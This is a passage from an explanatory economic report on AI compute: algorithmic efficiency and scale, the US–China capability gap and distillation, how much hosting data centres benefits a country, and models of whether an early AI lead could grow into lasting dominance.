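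Gundlach and colleagues then looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained models of many sizes using the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, its predecessor. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. With the other innovations they reviewed, the total reduction in compute is about 3,400-fold at that scale, but perhaps only 20-fold for a very small developer. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computers much more than those with small ones.

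An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains an extreme version of this idea, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. If the leader's T is 100 and the follower's is 10, raising A from 10 to 100 increases the leader's capability from 1,000 to 10,000 but leaves the follower's at 100. The follower knows the new algorithms but doesn't have enough compute to benefit from them.

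The evidence for such a strong effect is thin. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. They also covered innovations only up to 2023, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for a similar effect in data on past models and found it negligible. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for such an effect and assumed that efficiency improves equally at every scale.

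The measured gain from scale also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary Transformers. A follower today trains Transformers too, so it doesn't have the LSTM's disadvantages. Past gains from scale therefore don't guarantee that a follower will fall further behind, though it would if the next important methods also favoured scale. In the worked example, if a year's new methods multiplied the leader's efficiency by six and the follower's by only four, the leader's advantage would grow from 10 to 15.

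*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large computers because they were using ever larger computers. Developers who expect to stay short of chips may look for a different kind of method and find it. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have produced important efficiency improvements, though American developers could read about them and use them too.

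### The United States and China as a test

Export controls have created something like a natural experiment. The United States and China both have highly skilled AI researchers, large companies and plenty of data, but the United States has much more compute. If compute matters, American models should be better, and the size of their lead should give some idea of how much it matters.

American AI models are better than Chinese ones. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, and most other estimates are similar. Qian also notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, despite frequent talk of China catching up. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese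 developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months and puts the real lag at around nine.

Stanford HAI counts 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones, a much smaller gap than the one in compute. This count doesn't measure how good the models are. Stanford HAI also finds that American models use the most training compute, but cautions that American developers have stopped reporting it, so outsiders have to estimate it.

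The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American developers have 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese developers, including the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on the past relation between compute and capability, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one that Epoch AI measures.

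Since 16 is four doublings, IFP's estimate implies that each doubling of compute puts a developer a little over three months further ahead. An American developer that lost half its compute would lose about three months of its lead. A country with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be about 22 months behind, if its researchers were equally good and the relation held at that scale. The first few doublings are cheap for a country that starts with very little compute, but the largest buyers have to spend tens of billions of dollars to gain the same three months.

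IFP's result closely matches the measured gap, but evidence on distillation is scarce, and IFP had to calibrate its estimate on a few cases, such as experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model. The expected lead is also uncertain. By Ho and colleagues' central estimates, a sixteenfold gap in compute would give a lead of about ten months rather than 13, so distillation and other borrowing would have to shorten it by only about three months.

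### How the leader's progress reaches the follower

Distillation lets a developer benefit from experiments that someone else paid for, but it takes a very large number of the stronger model's answers. In February, according to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected such answers from its models in about 16 million exchanges, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it attributed to Alibaba another 151 million exchanges, which were aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but China is also closest to the United States in agentic coding, where much of the copying appears to have taken place.

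To hinder distillation, OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%. But customers can still see what a coding model does when it edits files and runs tests on their machines, and a follower can learn from those actions. Resellers in China also provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell the resulting conversations as training data. If the defences worked and IFP's estimate is right, the gap would grow from about seven months towards 13.

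Followers save effort in other ways too. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride behind the leader to avoid the wind. They can read about techniques that others have already shown to work, or wait to buy training tasks and specialised datasets until these cost much less than American developers paid. They may also steal secrets. This help can keep a follower close to the leader, but the follower would lose it by taking the lead. China's position is therefore not good evidence that a country can reach the frontier independently with a sixteenth of the compute.

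Open-weight models spread capability even more widely, since anyone with enough hardware can download one and avoid the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues point out that such a release is irreversible. A country with no training cluster can get a model not far behind the frontier and needs only the chips to run it. This is the access effect at its strongest, but it depends on developers choosing to publish their weights, and Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

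The comparison between the two countries is also harder to interpret because Chinese developers mostly use American chips. Blablová and Rahman report that over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 for which Epoch AI had data were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. Smuggling and renting have kept up the supply of American chips, and any comparison that omits smuggled and rented chips makes Chinese developers look more efficient than they are. The comparison therefore reflects what China can do with limited access to American technology and can't show how far behind it would be with none.

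### What benchmark scores leave out

Two countries could have equally good models but very different capacity to run them. A benchmark tests a model on a fixed set of tasks, which takes little compute, so the score doesn't show how many people could use the model at once. If two developers had identical models and equally efficient chips, the one with 16 times as many chips for inference could do 16 times as much work.

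This matters more as models use more compute per answer. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they respond. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, but they cost much more to run. A country might match the leader's best test score and still be unable to offer that quality to most of its businesses.

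Even the largest developers have been short of capacity. In 2026 Anthropic, which already had over a million H100-equivalents, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another, according to Epoch AI. Revenue gives some indication of the difference in scale between the US and China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Lower prices and weaker demand may explain part of the gap, so it doesn't directly measure a compute shortage.

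Benchmark scores can also make models look more alike than they are. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. This is good evidence that a small developer can do a lot with better data, but not that the two models are equally useful for all kinds of work. Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks probably overrepresent mathematics and reasoning, and that results often depend on how much inference compute the tester allows.

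A shortage of compute for experiments is even harder to see in a score, because it affects the next model more than the current one. A developer with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, and has to test them on smaller models. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that such a developer could miss some of the most valuable methods, because a method that improves large models may do little for small ones, or even harm them. The developer might then abandon a method that a competitor with more chips tests on a larger model and finds useful.

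## Does hosting compute make a country richer?

A data centre makes its host country richer, but usually by much less than the announced investment. Most of the money buys imported equipment, the profits go to the owner, and few people work at the site once it opens. The largest potential gain comes from using AI, which a country can do with machines abroad.

### Four routes from compute to income

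Compute can raise national income through construction, profits, local spillovers and productivity. Only construction and spillovers depend on where the data centre stands.

| Route | Who gains | Must the data centre be at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Builders and local suppliers | Yes |
| Profits | The owners of the data centre and its chips | No |
| Local spillovers | Nearby workers, businesses, homeowners and local governments | Yes |
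| Productivity | The firms, public services and people who use AI | No, if they can rent access |

Supporters of a project often count gains from all four. *Data Centers* (2026), an article about computing infrastructure in Brazil and elsewhere, argues that a data centre should get credit for the jobs its computing makes possible as well as the jobs on site. The jobs that depend on its computing may be real, but most would exist wherever the machines were, as long as employers could rent computing at a similar price.

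### What a $10 billion data centre leaves behind

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so imported equipment adds nothing to it. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave ColoradoBiz the example of an American shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000. American GDP rises by roughly the $500 difference.

Taiwan clearly earns a great deal from AI compute that other countries host. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found that world trade in three customs categories covering AI servers, the boards inside them and graphics cards came to $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. The total is approximate because the categories include some ordinary computers and miss some AI equipment. In the second quarter, Taiwan's exports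 of these goods to the United States equalled about 14% of its GDP. Mexico's equalled about 4.5%, according to the Federal Reserve's data for the same study. These exports contain imported parts, so they add less than that to either country's GDP.

To see what the host earns, take a $10 billion data centre with these assumed figures:

- **Cost:** imported equipment costs $7.5 billion, and building work and equipment from domestic suppliers cost $2.5 billion.
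- **Ownership and sales:** a foreign company owns the centre and sells all its computing to customers abroad for $3 billion a year.
- **Supplies:** the centre spends $200 million a year on electricity and other supplies, all produced at home.
- **Jobs:** 600 permanent staff earn $100,000 each.
- **Tax:** the owner pays $150 million a year.
- **Lifetime:** the imported equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 25.

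During construction, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $7.5 billion, so the project adds $2.5 billion to GDP. This happens once, and the true gain is smaller if the builders would otherwise have worked on something else. After the centre opens, its $3 billion of annual sales divides up as follows:

| Use of the revenue | Amount per year | Does it stay in the host country? |
|---|---|---|
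| Replacing worn-out equipment and buildings | $1.6 billion | Mostly not |
| Profit after tax | $990 million | No |
| Electricity and other supplies | $200 million | Yes |
| Tax | $150 million | Yes |
| Wages | $60 million | Yes |

The whole $3 billion counts towards the host's GDP, because GDP includes foreign owners' profits and does not subtract depreciation. But only $410 million, or about 14%, goes to the host's workers, suppliers and government. If the government waived the tax to attract the project, that would fall to $260 million.

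If the owner were domestic, another $990 million a year would stay in the country, but domestic investors would first have to invest $10 billion. If they could have earned 7% on that money elsewhere, they would give up $700 million a year, leaving a net gain of $290 million a year.

The figure of 600 jobs roughly matches Illinois, where AIER's *Plan of Record*, citing the subsidy-tracking group Good Jobs First, reports 339 jobs for $5.4 billion of investment. Industry estimates are much higher. *Data Centers* reports a Brazilian industry estimate of 1,860 permanent jobs, and 12,560 during construction, for a 100-megawatt AI data centre costing 25 billion reais. At five reais to the dollar, that would be about 3,700 permanent jobs per $10 billion.

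A data-centre company helped to commission the Brazilian estimate, which comes from an input-output model. These models use past purchases between industries to calculate how much extra activity a project would create among suppliers. Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, objects that the usual version counts every data-centre job as new to the region, even if the person hired left another employer to take it.

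Imports reduce how much AI investment adds to growth, even in the United States, the home of Nvidia. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimated that AI investment added 0.73 percentage points to American growth in the first quarter of 2026 after subtracting imported computers and parts, in an economy growing at an annual rate of 2.1%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Imports took away 0.45 points, nearly two-fifths of what the contribution would otherwise have been.

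The real deduction may be larger, since computers are only part of what a data centre imports. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) puts American imports of AI-related goods at $379 billion in 2025. Computing hardware made up only about half, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), and the rest was electrical, cooling and network equipment. The import bill also recurs, because a country has to buy each new generation of equipment to benefit from its efficiency, as *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) points out.

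### Effects on the surrounding area

Data centres tend to open in places that are already doing well, which makes their local effects hard to measure. *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) addresses this by comparing American counties that got a large data centre with counties where a company announced one and then cancelled it. The study uses about 1,500 facilities, 52 cancelled projects and employment records from 2003 to 2024.

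Employment in data processing rose by 56% over the first decade and in telecommunications by 43%. Both industries are small in most counties, so a typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages didn't change, and house prices rose by 2% to 5%. The telecommunications jobs appeared only around data centres that large cloud and AI companies built for themselves, not around those whose owners rent out space.

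These results replace more favourable ones. Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* reports Bahar and Wright's earlier finding that total private employment rose by 4% to 5% and wages by 3% to 4%. The wage gain disappeared when they enlarged the sample. The new estimates could change again because the comparison group has only 52 cancelled projects.

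Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, predicted each county's data-centre growth after 1995 from two older facts: its distance from long-haul fibre-optic cables and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They combined these with the growth of data-centre revenue in China and the rest of the world, which no single American county could have caused. Counties with more predicted growth gained jobs and businesses, and their house and electricity prices rose. The estimated effect on total payroll was less reliable. However, nearby cables and an educated population would also have helped other internet businesses, so some of the growth attributed to data centres may have come from those businesses.

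The evidence on how data centres affect electricity prices is mixed. Alvarez and colleagues find increases, but *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that doubling data-centre capacity lowers residential prices by 3.5%. Prices may fall because a large new customer shares the fixed costs of the grid, but this can happen only while the grid has spare capacity. Both studies also rely largely on years before the AI boom. Bahar and Wright note that in the grid region covering 13 eastern and midwestern states, power supply costs recently rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, with data centres accounting for nearly two-thirds of the increase.

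National income can rise by less than local income, because a firm that moves from one county to the next adds to income in its new county but not in the country as a whole. GDP also leaves out pollution. In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, Muller (2026) values the damage from American data centres' emissions at about $25 billion (range $10 billion to $33 billion), or about 5% of the industry's GDP.

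### Countries that use AI and countries that host it

Heavy use of AI does not seem to depend on having the most domestic compute. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) cites Microsoft estimates that 16.3% of people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest shares, and the United States ranked 24th.

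According to the Federal Reserve's count of known clusters in July 2025, the United States had about 17 times as much AI compute as the European Union. It had seven times as much as all countries outside the US, China and the EU combined, a group that includes Singapore and the Emirates. Total compute is therefore a poor guide to how much a country uses AI. Compute per person might be better, because a small country can have a lot of machines for its size. But people also use AI in the many countries that host no public AI compute.

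A high rank doesn't necessarily mean a large economic benefit, and the American rank doesn't mean that few Americans use AI. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, put use in August 2025 at 55% of people but only 37% of workers. Richer countries tend to use AI more and can also afford more data centres, so even a strong correlation between hosting and use wouldn't show that hosting encourages use.

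Firms themselves report other obstacles to using AI. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, which CFR describes, 27% did not use AI and only 7% used it significantly. The most common barrier was a lack of AI skills, followed by incompatible systems. A nearby data centre would solve neither problem. This fits the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that countries gain most from a technology by spreading it widely.

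Estimates of the gain from using AI vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8% a year to labour productivity, or nearly 20% over a decade. Most of the gap comes from their different assumptions about how many tasks AI will improve and by how much, though they also use different measures of productivity, and Acemoglu's estimate predates much more capable models.

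Even Acemoglu's figure is large compared with the income from hosting. In a country with a GDP of $500 billion, a gain of 0.66% would be worth $3.3 billion a year, eight times the $410 million that the example data centre leaves in the country. If Acemoglu is right, a country with a GDP below about $62 billion could gain more from hosting.

If hosting compute by itself raised productivity, the benefit should appear first in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Soto and colleagues find that experiments on individual tasks consistently show gains, but that national productivity has not yet clearly changed. Industries more exposed to AI have faster productivity growth, but their growth was already faster beforehand. Earlier general-purpose technologies took years to affect the statistics, so the lack of a clear national change is weak evidence against a large eventual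 gain.

### If a chip could do a whole job

A stronger theory treats inference as a form of labour. If an AI system can do a whole job, the chips running it resemble workers, and the number of chips available to a country sets the size of its AI workforce. The theory can be written as:

AI workers = number of chips × tokens per chip per year ÷ tokens needed for one worker's annual output

For the example data centre, assume that:

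- it has 170,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what 200 megawatts of recent Nvidia chips provide, and uses them all for inference;
- each produces 400 tokens a second and is busy half the time, which gives 6.3 billion tokens a year;
- a worker puts in 2,000 hours a year, and an AI system needs a million tokens to do an hour of that work, including its reasoning and failed attempts.

One job then takes 2 billion tokens a year. Each H100-equivalent does the work of about three people, and the whole centre does the work of about 535,000. In a country with 10 million workers, a site with 600 employees would add the equivalent of over 5% to the workforce. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, the number of tokens needed for an hour's work. At 10 million tokens, the figure would be about 54,000 workers, and at 100,000 tokens it would be more than 5 million.

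These AI workers wouldn't necessarily make the host rich. The centre's sales of $3 billion work out to about $5,600 a year for each AI worker. If each produced $50,000 worth of output a year, customers would gain nearly $24 billion a year after paying the rent, and in the example all the customers are abroad. The host would still get its $410 million. Its own firms could share in the larger gain by renting AI workers, but they could also rent them from another country.

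The location and ownership of chips would matter much more once AI could do whole jobs and there was too little compute to meet demand. Customers would then bid the rent up from $5,600 towards $50,000, and most of the gain would pass from the users to the owners of the chips. A country would want to own chips, or at least to tax the ones on its territory. If governments also stopped companies from selling compute across borders, each country would have only the AI workers its own chips could run. Owners might spend their higher rents on more chips, and growth could then become self-reinforcing.

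Parts of this theory are already visible. Soto and colleagues cite evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every several months, and they describe memory for AI chips as a tightening constraint. They also find that the cost of a given amount of chip performance has fallen steeply, and that firms still face large costs in fitting AI into their systems. A clearer sign that the theory has begun to apply would be chip rents rising with the value of the work AI can do, even as chips become cheaper to make.

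### An index that links compute to GDP

Some widely quoted figures relate compute directly to growth without addressing these questions. IEIT Systems, the Chinese server maker formerly known as Inspur, produced the *Global Computing Index 2022-2023* (2023) with the research firm IDC and Tsinghua University. The index scores 15 countries out of 100 and finds that each extra point goes with 0.17% more GDP. The effect is supposedly three times as strong above 60 points as below 40. The previous edition put the figure at 0.18% per point, according to Inspur Information. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) says each yuan invested in computing power drives 3 to 4 yuan of GDP growth.

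A correlation like this can't show that compute caused the growth. Countries that become richer buy more computers, and good education or government could increase both income and computing. Much of the index also measures general spending on technology. Its 20 components include phones and PCs, cloud services, robots and blockchain, and only two are specifically about AI. Some of this spending is part of GDP, which would produce a correlation even if the equipment sat unused.

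IEIT Systems infers the direction of causation from its finding that the index predicts GDP better than GDP predicts the index. But a linear regression with two variables fits equally well in both directions, because the fit depends only on their correlation. Any difference must come from how the researchers set up the two calculations. The claim about scores above 60 is even weaker, because only the United States and China score that high.

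The same publication says that each dollar of IT spending drives $29 of GDP and $15 of output in the digital economy. These figures appear to come from simply dividing GDP and digital output by IT spending. If IT spending is about 3.4% of GDP, then GDP is 29 times IT spending, whatever the spending achieves. By IEIT Systems' count, the digital economy makes up 50.2% of the 15 countries' GDP, and half of 29 is about 15. This method would make spending on anything look more productive when a country spent less on it.

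IEIT Systems also concludes that countries with an early lead in compute will pull further ahead as they invest more. This conclusion comes from a theoretical growth model of a closed economy, in which firms can use only the compute installed in their own country. Most countries get their AI by renting compute from abroad, which the model leaves out.

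## When would an early lead grow instead of shrinking?

An early lead grows when its advantages extend it faster than rivals can close the gap by copying and investing. Economists have modelled several ways this could happen with AI, but no one has measured most of the quantities that decide the outcome. The best-studied possibility is that AI speeds up AI research. A rough calculation from September 2026 suggests this effect was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

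### A model with two economies

RAND's idea of a decisive economic advantage comes from a mathematical model of a leader and a follower. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) sets the model in a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. A shortage of workers would therefore no longer limit what a country produces.

The model tracks four gaps between the two economies. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, and the deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use it. The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI. The capital gap is the difference in other productive assets, such as factories. The model calculates the income gap from these four.

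The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it pulls ahead for reasons outside the model. After that the head start fades, and copying and saturated markets tend to shrink the gaps between it and its rivals. Three kinds of feedback can widen the gaps instead. First, better AI may help build still better AI. Second, wider use of AI may produce data and experience that improve it, which then leads to still wider use. Third, the leader may spend its higher income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn more.

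Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. Doubling a log gap squares the ratio, so a leader that was 1.5 times ahead becomes 2.25 times ahead. Once the head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations govern technology and deployment:

yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

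Here λx and λz are the rates at which the two gaps fade, and are negative if they do fade. β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens use. A positive λx means that the technology gap feeds on itself, as it might if AI improved itself. If both rates are negative, the lead still grows when

β × ρ > λx × λz

Suppose the technology gap fades at 15% a year and the deployment gap at 20%. The right-hand side is then 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. If β is 0.4 and ρ is 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which is larger, so the lead grows. A technology gap of 1 would support a deployment gap of 0.3 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5. That would add 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 a year to the technology gap, while copying would remove only 0.15.

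Together, the two equations imply that the log gap grows by about 17% a year in the long run, doubling every four years. A leader that started with 1.5 times the follower's income would have 2.25 times the follower's income after four years, about five times after eight and 100 times after 14.

When β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead shrinks. It shrinks slowly, with a half-life of nearly ten years, because the feedback replaces part of what copying removes. After a decade, the same leader would still be ahead by a factor of about 1.2. A lead can therefore matter for many years without being a lasting advantage in RAND's sense.

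### When hardware runs short

Growing use of AI eventually runs into a shortage of hardware. The leader can then use only as much AI as its hardware allows, and its lead depends on how much of its income it turns into more. With μ for the strength of that reinvestment and λh for the rate at which a hardware lead fades, the lead grows, if capital adjusts quickly, when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

With the same technology decay of 15%, a hardware decay of 20% and a β of 0.4, the lead fades if μ is 0.05 and grows if it is 0.06. Sytsma equates μ with the share of GDP that goes into AI infrastructure, so the tipping point in this example is about 5.5% of GDP a year. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4% of GDP in late 2025. Even at 10% of GDP, which Sytsma describes as wartime mobilisation, the log gap would grow by only about 8% a year.

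A hardware shortage slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead, because a follower with a smaller income can't buy the hardware it would need to catch up. Slow investment in other capital delays the income gap, but such delays can't stop a lead that is already self-reinforcing when hardware is plentiful.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, simulating 20 years each time. The lead eventually faded in about 21% of runs and grew in the rest. In 51% of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 years.

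In this model, a longer head start made the lead larger but hardly changed whether it grew. With fast-adjusting capital, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46% of runs after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one, but the lead faded in 20% to 22% of runs regardless of the head start's length. Being early is not enough to make a lead last because, in the model's equations, the strength of feedback and decay determines whether a gap grows or shrinks, regardless of its initial size.

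The 51% is not a forecast, because it depends heavily on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fading or growth of a technology lead (λx) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Lower end from how fast research loses its value; upper end from an estimate of what automated AI research could do |
| Fading of a deployment lead (λz) | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
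| Fading of a hardware lead (λh) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| Reinvestment in hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | From roughly current spending to wartime mobilisation |
| Learning from deployment (β) | 0 to 1 | Guess |
| Effect of better AI on deployment (ρ) | 0 to 1 | Guess |
| Severity of hardware shortages | 0.1 to 0.9 | Guess |
| Output of an AI worker relative to a human | 1 to 16 times | Mostly a guess |

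The range for λx matters most. Every value between −0.30 and 0.50 was equally likely, so about five runs in eight had a positive value, which always makes the lead grow. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive value, and the other 82 came from the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative value. If Sytsma had capped the range at zero, only about 5% of runs would have reached a hundredfold gap, and more than half would have converged.

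The upper limit of 0.50 depends on several assumptions. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that recent software progress has doubled effective compute about every six months, or 1.4 a year in natural logarithms, and that automating AI research could make this progress three to six times faster. Sytsma chose a fourfold speed-up, which adds three times the original pace, then assumed that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Multiplying 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 gives about 0.5. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1.

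This calculation also has a units problem. Its result is the amount that faster research would add to the log gap each year, whatever the gap's size. The model instead multiplies that result by the gap, so a bigger lead grows faster. The two methods agree only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead.

The ranges for β and ρ also make growing leads more likely. The product of the two decay rates is at most 0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11. If β and ρ can each be anything from 0 to 1, their product exceeds 0.11 about two-thirds of the time. Yet only two runs reached a hundredfold gap through learning from deployment alone. In most other runs, the leader ran short of hardware first, and reinvestment then became the main driver of its lead. If AI does not improve itself, compute is therefore central in the model, but extreme dominance becomes rare.

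Sytsma notes that the model also keeps the feedback strengths fixed, leaves out alliances and most trade, and assumes that followers don't try harder as they fall further behind. If they did, some leads that grow without limit in the model would stop growing at a large but finite size.

### Could a follower still act?

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, for instance through technical standards and procurement rules. Each response had a weak, a medium and a strong version. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented within the 20 years.

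| Type of run | Response | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | Full-stack denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Self-improving AI | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No self-improving AI | Full-stack denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| No self-improving AI | Ecosystem containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Denial works much better against leads built on hardware and deployment than against leads that come from AI improving itself, though the lower half of the table covers only about 80 runs. Acting earlier helps a little in the self-improvement case, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it starts soon enough.

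Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength. The results support this less clearly when AI doesn't improve itself. In that case, moving from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate, and a moderate delay made strong denial only slightly less effective. A country with a fifth of its rival's income also probably couldn't cut off the rival's supplies. Sytsma didn't test the response that most governments are considering, which is to build more compute of their own.

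### Decisive strategic advantage

Strategists worry about economic leads partly because a lead might give one country power over others. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom used it for a lead in technology and other areas large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". People who favour racing for AI seldom use the term. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has instead written of "robust military superiority".

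A decisive economic advantage concerns only the economic balance, not whether the leader could or would use its wealth to dominate others. Nuclear weapons, for example, might let a much poorer country resist.

Believing in a lasting advantage can be dangerous even if the belief is wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that the United States faces serious security risks from an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and enduring lead. They favour making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

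### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues in its essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the leading AI country could achieve dominance peacefully, coming to make up nearly all of the world economy just by growing faster than other countries. He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

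Economies have mostly grown exponentially in recent history. If two countries both grow at 2% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson expects AGI and capable robots to change this, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output and better technology. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth this much.

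Davidson illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

A country's output after t years is Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts with an output of 8 and the follower starts with 1. The leader first grows at 8% a year and the follower at 1%. After ten years the leader produces 8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 40 and the follower 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1.11, so the ratio has risen from 8 to 36. By then the leader is growing at 40% a year and the follower still at about 1%.

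The same formula makes the leader's output infinite after 12.5 years, so it can describe only a limited period. It also assumes that neither country trades with the other or copies its technology.

Countries that trade with each other behave more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they had the same technology and traded with each other. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

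Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%. Britain had far more room to grow, though, because it started from a much smaller share. The argument is more plausible for an alliance than for a single country, because the United States and its allies already produce over half of world output.

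Mutual dependence could limit an early lead, because no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading with the rest of the world, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Davidson replies that a leader might accept a temporary loss or withdraw gradually. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a leader with 60% of the world economy would still have 60% of the smaller total.

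This reply depends on everyone losing the same share of output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and everyone else with 40. If the leader's output falls by three quarters and the others' by half, the leader has 15 units and the others have 20. The break would then put the others on course to outgrow the leader. A country that is ahead in AI but relies on foreign suppliers for its chips could be in this position.

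Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that an early lead would grow. Followers can adopt technologies without discovering them, as Japan and China did while catching up in the twentieth century. A leader's companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are. German factories might use American AI to build advanced robots in Germany, and those robots could build the next generation there. To stop this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies.

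An early lead could grow if followers copied too slowly to keep up. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster while the follower relied on human engineers, the leader would make a century of progress, at today's pace, in the year the follower took to copy a product. But followers would probably have capable AI too, which should speed up copying as well as invention. The outcome would then depend on how far the follower's AI lagged behind the leader's and whether the leader would sell the follower better AI.

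Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through an American-led bloc that tightened today's export controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try it.

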